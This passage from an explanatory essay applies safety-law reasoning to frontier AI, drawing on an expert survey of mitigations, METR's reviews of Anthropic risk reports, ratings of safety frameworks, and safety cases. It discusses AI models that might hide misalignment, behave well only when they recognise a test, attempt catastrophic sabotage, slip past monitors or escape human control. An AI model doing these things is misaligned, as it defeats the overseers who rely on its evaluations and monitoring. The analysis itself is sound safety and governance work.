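As with the rail crashes, an incident does not prove that the earlier decision was wrong. American courts also generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, so as not to discourage repairs. But a published account of one failure can be used as evidence of what the company knew when the next one happened, which gives a developer some reason to disclose little.

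## Expert surveys, outside reviews and safety cases

When nobody can measure a mitigation's efficacy, developers and regulators have to rely on judgement. They can survey experts about mitigations in general or have outsiders review one company's evidence. A developer can also set out its own reasoning in a safety case. So far none of these has produced a reliable figure for *e*, but some help with other parts of the reasonably practicable test.

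### What 76 experts thought would work

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 specialists to judge 27 mitigations, and 76 completed the survey. Their fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, elections, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. They rated how far they agreed that each mitigation would effectively reduce each of four risks, and chose the ten they thought would work best together.

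The table gives the eight measures that did best on both questions. The percentages vary because respondents judged each risk separately.

| Measure | Share who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70% to 86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62% to 87% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63% to 83% |
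| Whistleblower protections | 66% to 75% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and similar governance | 59% to 79% |
| Risk limits, set by a third party, that trigger a halt | 51% to 78% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% |

Of the four kinds of mitigation that developers debate most, only filtering is in the table. The survey included RLHF and similar methods under the name "harmlessness training", but they did not make the top eight. Most of the top eight measures produce information or change who makes decisions, so they reduce risk only if somebody acts on the result. At an earlier workshop, one participant said that audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and will stop the models that fail.

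The percentages show how many experts agree that a measure reduces a risk, not how much of the risk it removes. If 84% of experts agree that filtering reduces a risk, filtering could still remove much less than 84% of it. Suppose every expert thinks one measure removes 5% of a risk, while half think another removes 60% and half think it removes nothing. The first could get 100% agreement and the second only 50%, although the experts' average estimate for the second is 30%, six times as high.

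Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Respondents therefore judged an ideal version of each measure. Automatic train protection would have rated well under those assumptions, but it was switched off on the train that crashed at Southall. The survey also largely left out costs, and Uuk and colleagues warn that respondents who agreed a measure would work did not necessarily support adopting it.

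Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry. Academics and non-profit staff made up 80% of the sample, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that these groups worry more about AI than people in industry do. Another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it. "Sharing safety cases" was among the lower-rated measures, but the paper's table describes it in the same words as another measure, disclosing to a regulator how a company makes important decisions. If respondents saw that description, their ratings are weak evidence of their views on safety cases.

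The survey is more useful on feasibility. At least 91% of respondents thought each measure was technically feasible, and 98% thought filtering was. Most of these experts would disagree with a developer that called filtering technically impossible, though the developer could still argue that filtering costs too much for what it achieves.

A different survey could help judge efficacy. At a disproportion factor of 10, the £2 million monitoring system in the earlier example had to remove 4% of the risk to be worth its cost. Researchers could describe the system and the danger to experts, then ask whether the system would remove at least that much of the risk. That question is easier to answer than one about the exact efficacy. Researchers could also ask the experts to predict the results of tests nobody has run yet, such as how many hours a specialist would need to break a new model's safeguards.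 They could then give more weight to the experts who predicted well, though those experts may be no better than others at judging rare disasters.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can examine evidence that survey respondents never see. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document that covers the dangers of its models from February to July. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the first report, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

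In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

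This reasoning matters because the risk can be low even if the mitigations do nothing. Let *c* be the yearly chance that a model is capable of causing a disaster and has an opportunity to do so, *t* the chance that it would then try, and *m* the chance that the attempt would get past the safeguards:

yearly chance of disaster = *c* × *t* × *m*

If *c* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster cannot exceed 1 in 10,000, even if the model would certainly try and the safeguards would never stop it. A reviewer can therefore call the risk low without knowing *t* or *m*. If *c* is 1 in 10 for the next model, keeping the risk within 1 in 10,000 requires *t* × *m* to be no more than 1 in 1,000, so training and safeguards together must prevent at least 99.9% of the disasters that the model could cause. An earlier review that relied on *c* alone would be no evidence that they can.

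Anthropic could therefore cite METR's agreement as evidence that the likelihood of disaster, *p*, is lower, but not as proof that its monitoring works. A lower *p* makes any mitigation less valuable. In the earlier example, a developer could leave out the monitoring system if the yearly chance of disaster was only 1 in 100,000. But that would hold only until a more capable model arrived, and the developer might then need the system before it had time to build it.

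A year earlier, METR (2025) had used a similar argument when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. The argument weakens as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models could automate research had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to reveal a limit. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

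Reviewers can also expose a weak argument. Anthropic's previous report had rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low", but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence, mainly a survey of 16 staff, did not adequately support that rating. METR had also warned in March 2026 that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

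A review's value depends on what the reviewers could see and publish. The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. For the November work, METR received extensive non-public data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material.

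The redactions may be justified, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help less careful companies. But a court could not easily rely on a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it, especially since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with legal powers could inspect the evidence in private. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 may also get better access, if the state insists on it.

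A reviewer who relies on a company's account may repeat its mistakes. The blog commentary on Anthropic's report describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it revised its earlier rating of one chemical and biological risk for the worse. Anyone who had reviewed the earlier rating from Anthropic's own documents would have assumed that the classifiers were fully working. The 2026 International AI Safety Report acknowledges that real-world evidence on safeguards is still limited, so reviewers cannot easily use general research to fill gaps in a company's account.

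### What developers promise in advance

A reviewer who judges whether a risk is acceptable needs to know what the developer means by "acceptable". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

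Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. In the earlier example, a developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 knew before release that its monitoring system had to remove 90% of the risk. If the developer had promised only to avoid "severe" risk, nobody could have worked out what the monitoring had to achieve, and the developer could have decided what was required after seeing the results.

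Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each danger sign with a required level of protection. For example, if a model passes a certain test of biological knowledge, its safeguards must withstand a certain number of hours of expert attack. The company should explain why that protection would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, and stop development or release if it cannot provide that protection. The company would then have to state in advance what evidence it would accept, although this would not measure efficacy.

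The scores measure what companies have written down. A company may have better safeguards than its framework describes, or may not follow the framework. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. The ratings and the Uuk survey are not fully independent, because Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the ratings, had answered the survey.

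The ratings are better evidence of what is practicable. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If one developer already publishes detailed thresholds, another can hardly claim that publishing them is impossible. A court could hold, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that most of an industry has been too slow to adopt an affordable precaution.

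However, Stelling and colleagues found that several company commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The old commitment was somewhat like a rule that gives no credit to an unproven mitigation, since both prevent the company from proceeding until it has evidence.

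### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough for our own staff to use", and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. Nuclear and aviation companies have long written safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) that AI developers do the same. In November 2026 OpenAI described its adoption of safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

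Stelling and colleagues list three common arguments in safety cases for advanced AI. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, or that the model is unlikely to try. METR's October review relied mostly on the first. A developer has to make the second argument to get credit for monitoring and the third to get credit for safety training.

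Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its argument about misalignment makes eight numbered claims and expresses uncertainty in words. For example, it calls catastrophic harm from some known kinds of misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from hidden misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

These phrases are rough statements of efficacy. If "somewhat likely" meant a 55% to 75% chance, the safeguards would be good enough for a decision that required a 40% reduction in risk, but not for one that required 90%. If a developer put a range beside each phrase, it would be much easier to check whether its safeguards are good enough for a given decision.

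Anthropic also concludes that severe hidden misalignment of this kind is "very unlikely", which is stronger than the conclusion it draws from any one of its four reasons. It says that its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". It says that its experience with adversarially designed training and the way it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

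Combining several reasons to doubt hidden misalignment can be valid, depending on how independent the reasons are. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before considering the reasons, and each reason halves the odds. Four independent reasons would reduce the odds to 1 to 64, a chance of about 1.5%. If all four repeated the same information, the odds would fall only to 1 to 8, a chance of about 11%. Several of the reasons could fail together if the model recognised tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that this evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

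### Carrying doubt through to the conclusion

Suppose a developer is writing a safety case for the monitoring system. The monitor has to see the model's actions and recognise the harmful ones, and staff have to stop those in time. The range for recognition comes from the AISI experiment in which a monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of attacks. The other ranges are invented, and the calculation assumes that all harmful actions are equally serious.

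| Claim | Evidence | Supported range |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees the model's actions | Inspection of the records | 95% to 100% |
| It recognises the harmful ones | Staged attacks | 77% to 99.8% |
| Staff stop them in time | Unannounced drills | 50% to 90% |
| The system prevents the harm | The three ranges multiplied | 37% to 90% |

At a disproportion factor of 10, the system has to remove only 4% of the risk to break even, so the developer must install it. At a factor of 1, the break-even efficacy is 40%, which is just inside the range. The evidence is clearly too weak for a release that requires a 90% reduction, because even the best result is slightly below that. A regulator could also cap the top of the range with a claim limit like the one for reactor software.

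The table also helps the developer decide what to improve. If better detection raised the lowest figure for recognition from 77% to 95%, the system would prevent at least 45% of the harm. If a larger night shift raised the lowest figure for staff response from 50% to 80%, the system would prevent at least 59%. The developer should hire the extra staff first unless they would be much more expensive than better detection.

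### Where ALARP enters

A safety case for a British regulator has to support the conclusions that the remaining risk is tolerable and that no further precaution is reasonably practicable. A developer could prove the first and still fail on the second by leaving out an easy precaution, such as checking that a test network is closed.

The second conclusion requires a list of the measures the developer rejected. For each one, it should give the cost, the break-even efficacy and the reason for thinking the true efficacy is lower. As with ONR's second question, calling the efficacy "uncertain" is not enough.

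A statement that harm is "likely to be mitigated" does not help much here, because it covers all the safeguards together, while ALARP concerns whether to add the next one. A set of safeguards that prevents 80% of the harm may still lack a cheap safeguard that would prevent half of the remaining harm.

OpenAI's reviews at each stage could suit the reasonably practicable test well. A model without internet access that only a few researchers use exposes fewer people to harm than a public product, so the developer needs to prove less in its safety case. But at each stage the developer has to reconsider the measures it rejected earlier, because a monitor that was not worth having for 50 researchers may be required for 50 million customers.

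### When a safety case is too tidy

A safety case can make weak evidence look orderly. If the developer in the example had marked each of its three claims "supported", readers would not know that the system might prevent only 37% of the harm. The person writing the case usually knows what conclusion the company wants, and a long document with numbered claims can discourage readers from questioning that conclusion.

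In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating several years without a disaster as proof that its safeguards worked.

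The criticism is stronger for AI, because aircraft engineers know how to test a fuel pipe. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that plans for outsiders to verify safety cases are premature, because companies do not yet make standard claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute.

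The best reply is that without a safety case the evidence would be just as weak, and harder to find. METR could challenge Anthropic's conclusions in detail because Anthropic had written down its reasons. Numbered claims let a critic attack one step without rejecting the whole argument, and let the developer record what would change its mind. The reply is convincing only if critics can see the evidence, which is why Cotra wants companies to publish more of it. When most of the important evidence is redacted, outsiders can check an argument's structure but not whether its premises are true.

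Regulators could reduce the danger by paying a separate team to write the case against the system. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude, which may catch logical errors cheaply. But the review is poor independent evidence about whether Claude models are misaligned, because a misaligned reviewer might hide the problem, and an honest one might share the blind spots of the models it reviews.

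Safety cases also need regular updating. During the eleven-month classifier gap, any claim based on those classifiers would have been partly false, however carefully the developer had reasoned at the start. A developer can guard against this by automatically checking that the safeguards are on and by naming in advance the events that require a new review, such as a successful jailbreak or a more capable model.

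In a British prosecution, a careful safety case could be the developer's main evidence. Unlike the Coal Board in *Edwards*, the developer would have a dated document showing that it had weighed the risk against the cost before anything went wrong. The prosecution could also learn from it which doubts the developer knew about. The developer might be tempted to leave those doubts out, but its defence would be much weaker if its own tests or staff messages later revealed them.
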